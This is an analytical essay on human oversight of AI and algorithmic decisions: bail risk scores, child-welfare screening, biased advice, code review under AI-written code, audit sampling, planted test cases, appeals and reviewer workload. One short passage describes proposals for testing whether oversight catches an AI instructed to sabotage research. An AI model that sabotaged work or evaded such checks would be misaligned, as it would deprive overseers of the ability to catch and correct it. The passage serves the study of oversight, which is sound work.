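Courts in dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and criminal record. It rates the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial, with a separate warning for violent crime. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation either to release the person without a deposit or to require cash bail.

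*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Case numbers were assigned in order of arrival, and they in effect randomised whether the judge received the score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from this trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* A second trial, in four Utah counties, randomised provision of the same score across defendants, and Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report on 9,855 cases in *Triage Score*. The table is calculated from their published figures.

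| Share of all cases | Dane County, no score | Dane County, with score | Utah, no score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was against simple release | 36% | 35% | 34% | 36% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
| Judge and recommendation differed | 30% | 24% | 58% | 52% |

In both Dane County and Utah, judges agreed with the score's recommendations about 6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but they still often departed from them. Dane County's judges were more lenient than the score and set bail about as often with it as without it. Utah's judges were far harsher than the score. When it recommended release, they set cash bail about 72% of the time if they saw the recommendation and 80% of the time if they didn't.

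It is hard to tell whether these changes were improvements, because nobody knows what a person held on bail would have done if released. Randomisation partly solves this because the two groups should contain equal shares of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If judges with the score release fewer such people, they must be setting bail for more of them. Using this comparison, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judges' error rate in Dane County. The best rule they found for when to show the score would have cut errors by about 1 percentage point.

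They also estimated that the score alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judges did, as would Llama 3, a language model given the same inputs. This is weaker support for human judgement than it sounds, because counting all errors equally favours whoever is more lenient. Only 5% of the defendants were later arrested for a violent crime, so a rule of releasing everyone would probably have made fewer errors about violence than the judges or the score.

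Imai and colleagues therefore vary how much harm they assume cash bail does in itself. The more harm they assume, the more often the Utah decisions made with the score turn out better. A court that puts little weight on that harm could reach the opposite conclusion from the same data.

The score's limited accuracy may partly explain its small influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial tools, including this one, scored between 0.64 and 0.73 at ranking people by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. Much better predictions might influence decisions more, although judges would still have to recognise them as better.

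### Child-welfare screeners with wrong scores

Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a model's score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or higher, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros, so some scores were too high or too low.

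*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the model should have produced. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest that staff chose well, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

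Staff did less well with scores that were too high. When the system flagged a report, they needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. They still investigated 57% of the reports that the system flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. Outside the highest scores, overestimates made little visible difference to their decisions.

These staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but a study of past decisions can't separate the causes. Staff may have investigated worrying calls regardless of the score, without noticing any errors in it.

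### Discriminatory recommendations

European law relies partly on human oversight to stop AI from discriminating. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether this oversight works in an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan.

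A third of the participants chose without AI advice. Another third had recommendations from a model that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had recommendations from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the first that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the biased model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the biased model from discriminating. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. Many participants had their own preferences, with Germans tending to favour Germans and Italians tending to favour Italians.

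In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that people followed each model's advice 55% of the time. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement, so the advice had only a weak influence. The Commission's own accounts of this result can sound like different findings, though both are compatible with the 55% rate. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one. The experiment is better evidence that people fail to filter out bias than that they defer to AI.

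The Allegheny staff could check a score against other sources. The professionals in this experiment saw only the same six facts about each applicant that the biased model used, so they had no extra information with which to correct it. A single choice also reveals little about bias, since preferring one man to one woman may be reasonable. Bias shows up across many decisions, where an auditor can look for it more easily than the person deciding the next case.

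Money may also have influenced participants' decisions, since they earned more if their chosen applicant did well at adding numbers or repaid more of a loan. The biased hiring model was more accurate than the fair one, at 91% compared with 85%, so following it could have looked more profitable, although the researchers had no separate data to confirm those figures. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

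### Changing the order of judgement

A recommendation shown with the case can steer what a person looks for. The company could instead show its clerk the model's answer only after she has given her own. It could also keep the two answers separate and have a second clerk settle disagreements, which is a form of independent double reading. Or it could require the first clerk to write down a reason before she sees the advice.

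The table compares the costs of these options for the 1,000 monthly claims, using made-up times. A first decision takes 3 minutes, a second look at a disagreement 2 minutes, a second clerk's decision 3 minutes, and a written reason 1 minute. A wrong decision costs $100.

| Order | Clerks' time | Cost | Extra right decisions needed to justify the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 50 hours | $2,000 | None |
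| Clerk first, then advice | 59 hours | $2,347 | 4 |
| Separate answers, second clerk settles disagreements | 63 hours | $2,520 | 6 |
| Clerk first with a written reason, then advice | 75 hours | $3,013 | 11 |

Small gains would cover the cost of the changes, but answering first doesn't guarantee any. The clerk still has to settle 260 disagreements with the model. If she always defers to it, the company pays her but gets only the 900 right decisions the model would have made without her.

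A second clerk has no answer of her own to defend, and the company can hide from her which answer came from the model. If she were right on 80% of the disagreements, the company would get 928 right decisions. That rate is optimistic, because claims on which a clerk and a model disagree are probably harder than average. If she were right on 65%, the total would be 889, fewer than the model gets alone. The MASAI trial doesn't show which rate is more realistic, because its radiologists saw the AI's score while reading.

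Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard questions with two possible answers and let them consult a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions. Before talking to the model, everyone recorded how likely they thought each answer was, and half also read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it brought no overall advantage.

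Encouraging people to doubt a good model helps only if they doubt it mainly when it is wrong. When a model is right on three-quarters of the questions, a 1-percentage-point drop in people's accuracy on those questions cancels a 3-point gain on the rest. When it is right on 90%, the same drop cancels a 9-point gain. Having people do more research isn't a reliable remedy either. In a second study, people looked up GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one's explanations for its wrong answers might be more persuasive.

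Having to write down a reason could make the clerk examine the claim more closely. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. But once the clerk has committed to a reason, she may defend it against good advice. The company should at least avoid asking for reasons only when she disagrees with the model, since that makes agreement the easier option. Allegheny County's rule for its highest scores also made agreement easier, because staff needed approval only to depart from the recommendation.

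A clerk who answers first also does the whole job herself, so the model saves her no time. Some people may do the whole job themselves whatever the design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 student answers. They often checked every answer individually, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

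The company could use the clerk-first order more cheaply as a test, by hiding the advice on a random 100 claims a month until the clerk has answered, at an extra cost of about $35. Once it knew the right answers, it could fill in the four cells of the earlier table with its own figures and count how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. One month would provide too little data, since a clerk who got 80 of 100 right might have a true accuracy from about 71% to 87%. After six months, the range would narrow to about 77% to 83%.

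## Reviewing finished work: staged release, sampling and appeal

A company can also let the AI finish its work and have a person check the result. The invoice company could hold every payment until a clerk releases it, which is staged release. It could pay first and audit a random sample afterwards. Or it could pay and review a payment only when a supplier appeals.

Only staged release puts the clerk in the loop, because a payment she ignores stays in the queue. With sampling and appeal, the payment goes out whether or not she acts, and it has usually passed its commit point before she looks. She is then out of the loop for that payment, although what she finds can change later ones. An appeal can sometimes reverse the effect, for example by restoring a post that a platform removed, but the removal stands if nobody complains.

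### Code review when AI writes most of the code

Code review is a common form of staged release. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, and many teams merge it into the shared code only after a colleague approves it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied this process at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

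Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain from AI was 1.46 times. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

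Review didn't keep up. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 310 afterwards. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers commented on about 65 pull requests instead of 39, but their share of the total fell from about 39% to 21%.

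Late in the period, the company began having AI review some pull requests and approving them automatically, so no person reviewed them. Careful human review remained slow. Among merged changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the surge. The company kept pace by giving fewer changes that kind of review.

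Other projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code had theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per line of code fell as output grew.

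### What a flat revert rate can show

The company's usual signs of quality barely changed despite the reduced review. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, also fell slightly.

The merge rate is a poor measure of quality, because a lenient reviewer lets good and bad changes through alike. The revert rate is more useful, because developers would probably have had to undo more changes if the company had begun shipping much more broken code. He and colleagues also checked whether authors opened more bug fixes in the week after an AI-authored change. They did, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same amount, which suggests they were busier in general. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, which seems right.

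A gradual or hidden decline in code quality could still leave the revert rate flat. Developers revert a change only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. If 2% of changes are faulty and developers revert half of them, the revert rate is 1%. If 4% were faulty and developers noticed and reverted only a quarter of them, the rate would still be 1%. The study has no evidence that this happened, but a company that reads less of its code could plausibly notice fewer of its faults.

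The revert rate can also stay flat or fall while the number of reverts rises. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, but pull requests rose faster, so the share reverted fell even though developers had more failures to deal with. Many faults never lead to a revert because a developer repairs them with a new change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these repaired old defects or new ones. Code that is hard to maintain may cause no visible trouble for years.

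### How many outputs to sample

An audit of randomly chosen outputs can find faults that nobody has noticed. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, that probability has to be 5% or less. When 1% of outputs are wrong, that takes 299 checks, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives the approximate number of checks needed.

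In the earlier deferral example, the invoice company's model flags 200 of the day's 2,000 invoices, and the other 1,800 contain 6 errors, or one in 300. Finding at least one of them with 95% probability takes about 900 checks. At 3 minutes each, that takes 45 hours and costs $1,800. The company could instead check 30 invoices a day for 30 days, at $60 a day, so that the sample also covers month-end rushes and different suppliers.

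These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error she checks. If she catches 80%, she needs about 1,120 checks.

Finding one error is also much easier than measuring the error rate. An audit of 900 invoices would find 3 errors on average, which gives an estimate of 0.33% but a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07% to 1%. The company can't tell from this whether the error rate among unflagged invoices is above 0.5%, the level at which reviewing all of them would pay for itself. Checking 9,000 invoices and finding 30 errors would narrow the interval to about 0.2% to 0.5% and cost $18,000.

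Small samples are better at detecting large failures. If a software update raised the error rate among unflagged invoices to 5%, a day's 30 checks would have a 79% chance of including at least one error. The company could therefore sample before the commit point, which would put a person in the loop for the whole batch even though she never looks at most of the payments in it. For example, a clerk could check 60 of the queued payments at four o'clock while the software holds the rest until she signs off the batch. She would have only an 18% chance of seeing an error at the usual error rate, but a 95% chance if the rate had risen to 5%.

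### Weighted samples

An auditor can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily where errors are more likely or more serious. She then has to correct for the uneven sampling when she estimates the overall error rate.

Over 30 days the company has 54,000 unflagged invoices. Suppose 5,400 come from new suppliers and 48,600 from established ones, and she checks 450 from each group.

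| | New suppliers | Established suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 5,400 | 48,600 |
| Checked | 450 | 450 |
| Errors found | 6 | 1 |
| Invoices that each check represents | 12 | 108 |
| Estimated errors | 72 | 108 |

She found 7 errors in 900 checks, or 0.78%, but this overstates the error rate because half her sample came from the riskier tenth of invoices. The weighted estimate is 180 errors in 54,000, or 0.33%. This estimate depends heavily on the single error from an established supplier. If she had missed that error, the estimate would have been 0.13%.

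Every invoice needs some chance of being selected for audit, including those the model rates as safe. An audit of only the 200 flagged invoices can find at most the 14 errors among them and misses the other 6. It can even make a failing model look better. Suppose the model deteriorates and still flags 200 invoices, but these contain only 7 of the day's 20 errors. The error rate among flagged invoices falls from 7% to 3.5%, while the number of errors that bypass review rises from 6 to 13.

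### Planted test cases

A company can measure how well a pipeline performs by sampling its outputs. To measure how well a reviewer performs, it can give her cases to which it already knows the answer, as Anthropic did when it replaced commands in its testers' approval requests with dangerous ones.

Staff who screen airport baggage rarely see a real bomb or gun, so many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes three purposes. The planted images make targets more common, which helps because people are worse at detecting rare ones. They also give screeners feedback on their performance, which real threats are too rare to provide. And they let the airport calculate each screener's hit rate,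 the share of planted images she detects. At many airports, EU rules require a screener who falls below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before she resumes work.

The average hit rate at the airport they studied was 88%. They asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the planted images were. Missed images made up a quarter of this sample but about a tenth of all planted images, so the researchers weighted the results to correct for the difference.

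Thirty-four percent of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. Some weapons appeared to pass through another object, and screeners had complained that others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images of weapons among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those of weapons inside bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose because most images seemed realistic. But screeners may detect the odd-looking images more easily than real weapons, in which case 88% is too high. They may also learn to look for the flaws.

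A hit rate, like any catch rate, should be reported with a false-alarm rate. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that each alarm leads to a second search, typically by hand and with a test for traces of explosives.

The invoice company could plant 4 bad invoices among the 160 that a clerk reviews each day. After 20 days she would have seen 80, at a cost of $160 in review time. If she caught 64, her catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 87%. The software would have to cancel the payment on every planted invoice, whatever she decided. The company should also vary the errors, because a test that used only changed account numbers would not measure whether she notices duplicates.

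Planting errors may raise the catch rate it is meant to measure. Her 160 invoices contain about 1.6 real errors, so adding 4 planted ones more than triples the number she sees. If the company stopped planting errors, it couldn't assume that she would still catch 80%.

Similar tests can check whether people would notice sabotage by an AI. Chan and colleagues propose that AI laboratories instruct a system to subvert their research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, and see whether their oversight detects it. Bodkin and colleagues, who describe this proposal, think it emphasises automated checks and could overlook whether the people responsible understand the work.

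Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to detect approvals by people who don't understand what they approve, which a revert rate can't do. An independent auditor would select an important piece of research, and the people responsible for it would have to explain it without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. If they couldn't, they would pause development and any release that depends on the work until they could. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its authority to release anything. Nobody would have to explain a model's internal workings better than the field currently can. But a good explanation doesn't prove that the work is correct, and Bodkin and colleagues present no trial of the audits.

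### Appeals and the cases nobody contests

Appeals use the knowledge of the people affected. A supplier knows when the company has underpaid it, and the owner of a deleted account knows what she posted. The reviewer has to look at only a small share of cases, so appeals can work at a scale that staged release couldn't.

The largest recent figures come from social media in Europe. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decision about their content or account, first with the platform and then with an independent body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them.

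Independent bodies hear far fewer cases and disagree with the platforms more often. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Disagreed after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Found for the user because the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |

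The reversal rate is 88% counting decisions by default and 59% counting only the content that the centre reviewed. The second figure better reflects the centre's opinion of the platforms' judgement, but it covers only cases in which the platform supplied the content. For account suspensions, platforms supplied content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and the centre disagreed with them in 35% of those cases.

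A later report from the centre, covering October 2025 to September 2026, gives a rate of 74% for nearly 5,000 reviewed cases, according to The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*. The disputes had also changed, so the rate doesn't show that platforms made more mistakes. From April 2026, fraud and scams were the most common subject of eligible disputes, and the centre found that 86% of the reported scam content that platforms had left up broke the platforms' rules.

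Counting duplicate appeals can change the approval rate. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, which reports data under the same law, says the company approved 42% of users' appeals. Excluding duplicates, which made up 10% of the appeals, raises the rate to 47%.

None of these percentages is an error rate, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 5% of the removals are wrong. If users appeal 40% of the wrong removals and 2% of the correct ones, a reviewer who makes no mistakes reverses 51% of the decisions she sees. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes.

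| | Wrong removals | Appeals against wrong removals | Appeals against right removals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 500 | 200 | 190 | 51% |
| Errors double | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 69% |
| 10% of rightly treated users appeal | 500 | 200 | 950 | 17% |

The platform makes as many mistakes in the last row as in the first, but its reversal rate is two-thirds lower because more people with no case appeal. In both rows, 300 wrongly treated users never appeal, so nobody corrects those errors. Some of these users may not know that they can appeal. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, recalls that most people in the EU had never heard of the independent bodies when they opened. He runs Appeals Centre Europe and has an interest in its growth, but the rise in disputes since then fits his account.

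A reversal may also be wrong, or reflect a different reading of the rules. It may come too late to help much, since the centre took 65 days on average. The centre's decisions don't bind the platforms, and it doesn't consistently learn whether they comply.

For the invoice company, the biggest gap is that overpaid suppliers have little reason to complain. A supplier that receives $500 too little will write within the month, but one that receives $500 too much may say nothing, and a fraudster certainly won't report it. A company that relied on complaints would therefore find its underpayments but miss many of its overpayments, which only a random audit would find.

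### Turning corrections into rules and training data

A reviewer's correction can also help prevent similar errors. If a clerk finds that the agent has paid the same invoice twice because the supplier sent it under two numbers, the company can add a software rule that holds any payment matching an earlier one in supplier, amount and date. It can also save a record of the case for the agent to retrieve when a similar one comes up. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents retrieve records of past work from a memory store and follow written procedures, so their behaviour can change while the model stays the same. Alternatively, the company can add the invoice to the training examples for the next version of its model.

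A rule takes effect immediately, and anyone can read or remove it. A saved case helps only if the agent retrieves it and applies it properly. Training can teach the model a pattern that nobody could write down as a rule, but it is the hardest of these changes to inspect or undo.

Each method also copies the clerk's mistakes. Suppose the company trains its model on her decisions about the 200 flagged invoices, 14 of which contain errors. She catches 80% of the bad invoices and wrongly holds 2% of the sound ones. On average, she marks 11.2 bad invoices and 3.7 sound ones as wrong, so about a quarter of the invoices labelled "wrong" are sound. The other 2.8 bad invoices are labelled correct.

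More data can partly compensate for such mistakes if they are random, but consistent mistakes are worse. In the deferral example, 6% of one supplier's invoices had the wrong tax treatment, and clerks caught only 5% of those. Among 1,000 reviewed invoices from that supplier, 60 would be wrong, and 57 of them would enter the training data as correct. The new model would learn to accept the wrong treatment and flag fewer of these invoices, so clerks would have fewer chances to notice the problem. If the company then tested the model against the clerks' decisions, it would count any mistakes the model shared with the clerks as successes.

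The company can reduce this risk by testing each new model on a separate set of invoices whose answers it has confirmed independently, for instance with a tax specialist or the supplier. It should draw some of these at random from the unflagged invoices, because flagged and disputed cases overrepresent the errors someone already suspects. It also shouldn't treat every approval as proof that an invoice was right. About half the pull requests in He and colleagues' study received an approval without a comment, which doesn't show whether the reviewer read the change.

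The company also needs to record who made each decision. Suppose it learns that a clerk spent March approving invoices without opening them. Deleting a rule she wrote would take a minute, but removing her influence from the model would mean retraining it without her examples, which requires knowing which ones are hers.

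## Staffing the human role: workload, authority and skill

So far, we have assumed that the invoice company's clerks are always free when an invoice arrives. Suppose the company's model flags 200 invoices over an eight-hour day, or 25 an hour, and two clerks review them. At 3 minutes a review, each clerk can clear 20 an hour, so the pair can clear 40 and are busy 62.5% of the time. Some invoices still wait, because several may arrive at once.

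### Why queues grow suddenly

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for the average wait. It assumes that invoices arrive at random, that both clerks draw from one shared queue, and that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones). Let *s* be the average review time and ρ the share of time the clerks are busy, which is the arrival rate divided by their combined capacity. For two clerks,

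*average wait* = *s* × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

At 25 flags an hour, the wait is about 2 minutes. If flags rise by half, to 37.5 an hour, the wait grows to about 22 minutes.

| Flags an hour | Time clerks are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 25 | 62.5% | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 4 minutes |
| 35 | 87.5% | 10 minutes |
| 37.5 | 94% | 22 minutes |
| 39 | 97.5% | 58 minutes |

At 40 flags an hour or more, the queue keeps growing and the average wait has no limit.

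The wait grows so fast because clerks clear a backlog only with their spare capacity. If 10 extra invoices arrive together when flags average 25 an hour, the clerks have room for 15 more reviews an hour and catch up in 40 minutes. At 37.5 flags an hour, they have room for only 2.5 more, so catching up takes four hours, and another burst will probably arrive before then. Clerks can't use quiet minutes earlier in the day to get ahead, because the invoices haven't arrived yet.

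These are long-run averages. At 37.5 flags an hour, the queue takes more than a day to reach its average length, so waits would be shorter if the clerks started each morning with an empty queue. Real invoices may also arrive in clumps, which lengthens waits, while more uniform review times shorten them. The formula is better for estimating the flag rate at which long waits begin than for predicting the exact wait.

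Sharing a queue also shortens waits, because neither clerk is idle while the other has a backlog. If each clerk had her own inbox, the average wait would be 5 minutes at 25 flags an hour and 45 minutes at 37.5.

A longer queue can also take a clerk out of the loop. In an earlier example, the software held each payment for 30 minutes and then sent it, so a clerk had to start her review within 26 minutes. At 25 flags an hour, fewer than one payment in 1,000 would wait longer than that for a clerk, but at 37.5 flags an hour, about 31% would.

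### What companies can do about a backlog

Suppose the company now has 300 flagged invoices a day, of which 21 are bad. It could hire a third clerk for $320 a day, which would cut the average wait from 22 minutes to 1. This would preserve the safeguard if the new clerk were as good as the others. But hiring and training take time, so the company would need colleagues who already know the work to cover a sudden surge.

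It could instead raise the threshold for review and release the 100 flagged invoices with the lowest risk scores. If 2 of those were bad, clerks would have caught 1.6 of them on average, so the change would cost $800 a day, more than the third clerk's wages. Saketos and colleagues' deferral system makes this adjustment automatically as its queue grows. Once the queue is full, the system has to accept the model's answer, however doubtful.

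Their model also shows why a company should act early. If one expert clears one case per round, the cases in a queue of 10 wait a combined 55 rounds. In a queue of 20, they wait 210, almost four times as many.

Shortening reviews to 2 minutes each would let two clerks handle 60 invoices an hour and cut the average wait to just over a minute. But if their catch rate fell by only 3 percentage points, the extra bad payments they missed would cost as much as the third clerk. If it fell from 80% to 60%, they would miss 4.2 more bad payments a day, costing $2,100. Clerks with a backlog may also hurry without being told to, and their manager would see only a shorter queue. She should therefore check queue length alongside the catch rate on planted cases.

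Finally, the company could let requests expire, but this preserves the safeguard only if the software treats each expired request as a refusal. The agent may then resubmit the payment, adding to the backlog.

### What oversight costs

The earlier figure of $2 a review covers only the 3 minutes a clerk spends on it. Two clerks cost $640 for a full day, which is $3.20 for each of 200 reviews. The difference pays for idle time, which keeps the queue short. The company can recover some of that cost by giving the clerks other work that they can put down when an invoice arrives.

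Human oversight can cost more than computing. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of an agent that does customer service in banking. Tokens, the units of text that companies pay for when they use a model, account for 20 to 25%. Oversight is a smaller share of the total cost, which also includes fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. The split would differ for tasks such as writing code, which use many more tokens.

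On these figures, halving the price of tokens would save about $11 of every $100 in variable costs, while halving the cost of oversight would save about $36. McKinsey advises companies to redesign their workflows so that fewer cases need review and each review is simpler. That is good advice if the redesign reduces the agent's mistakes or makes the review screen clearer. But raising the threshold for review would also reduce the number of reviews without reducing mistakes, and the savings would look the same in a budget.

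An agent can save money even when it needs a lot of human oversight. For customer onboarding at banks, McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of runs. In its example of opening an account, five to seven agents do the work and two to four teams of people oversee them, yet the total cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30.

Anthropic's 2026 study of its own workforce suggests that managing agents is taking up more of the work people do with AI. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that "meta-work" rose from 10% of the company's interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. According to Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, meta-work covers managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. Only part of it is review, and the percentages measure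 sessions, not working hours.

The study also found that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for people. This figure may overstate the bottleneck because, as Neely points out, it measures elapsed time and so includes the hours after someone has gone home for the night. An idle agent also costs far less than an idle clerk, so the delay matters to the company mainly when a customer or colleague is waiting too.

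Other figures from the study are better evidence of a shortage of attention. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports that in Anthropic's non-technical departments, reading everything the agents produced would take more than half of a working week. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer rose about 5.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026, while invoices processed per accounts-payable employee rose 1.4 times. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company. Anthropic builds the agents it uses, so other companies' experience may differ.

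### Who may decide, stop and release

A clerk with enough time also needs the authority to refuse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on supervising agents, that an overseer must want to do the job well, be competent to do it, and work somewhere that rewards good oversight.

Each request should have one named decision-maker. If the software sends a request to a shared inbox and nobody has to claim it, each clerk may assume that a colleague is handling it. The named person needs access to the evidence and the authority to refuse the request, because otherwise naming them only gives the company someone to blame.

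She also needs to be able to stop a payment without being penalised if it turns out to be sound. Suppose she thinks an invoice has a 20% chance of being fraudulent. Holding it saves the company $100 on average (20% of $500) and costs $16 (80% of the $20 cost of paying late), so the company should want her to hold it. But four out of five such invoices will be sound, and if her manager penalises her for each sound one she holds, she is safer approving them all. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Her manager could also judge her by her catch and false-alarm rates over many cases, rather than penalising each false alarm.

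Stopping something should usually require less authority than releasing it, because a mistaken stop is usually cheaper. The company might set these ranks:

| Person | May stop | May release |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Any payment, or the whole agent | Flagged payments up to $5,000 |
| Supervisor | The same | Payments up to $25,000, and any that a clerk has escalated |
| Finance director, with a second approver | The same | Larger payments, and a stopped agent |

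Each rank has its own queue. If clerks escalate 10% of 200 flagged invoices a day to one supervisor, and each takes her 15 minutes, she is busy for five hours of an eight-hour day and the average wait is 25 minutes. If they escalate 15%, the long-run average wait rises to almost four hours. An escalation rule therefore needs to specify a deputy and a deadline as well as the supervisor. According to a software executive's opinion piece in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Singapore's financial regulator has published guidance on how banks can authorise and record AI agents' actions and escalate them for human review.

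Separation of duties means nobody controls every step of a risky transaction. Before automation, one employee might have changed suppliers' details while another approved payments, so a fraudster had to fool both. An agent that does both jobs removes this protection, even if the company's written policy stays the same. The company can restore it by having one clerk confirm the new account number and another release the payment. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer shouldn't benefit when the agent's output is approved. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on closing a deal shouldn't review the agent's credit check on the customer.

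Two-person approval requires two people to agree to the same action. If each clerk catches 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%. But if the second clerk approves whatever the first has approved, they still catch only 80%. The software should therefore hide the first clerk's answer until the second has given hers, and confirm that the approvals come from two different people, not from one person and the agent.

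With independent reviews, 0.2% of the invoices that pass the first clerk are still wrong. A second $2 review therefore pays for itself only when an error would cost more than about $1,250. On a $40,000 payment it saves about $64 on average.

### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer who stops doing the underlying work may become worse at judging it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths.

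The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% across 648 examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

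But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and it had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods. Critics also pointed out that the centres did more colonoscopies after they introduced AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

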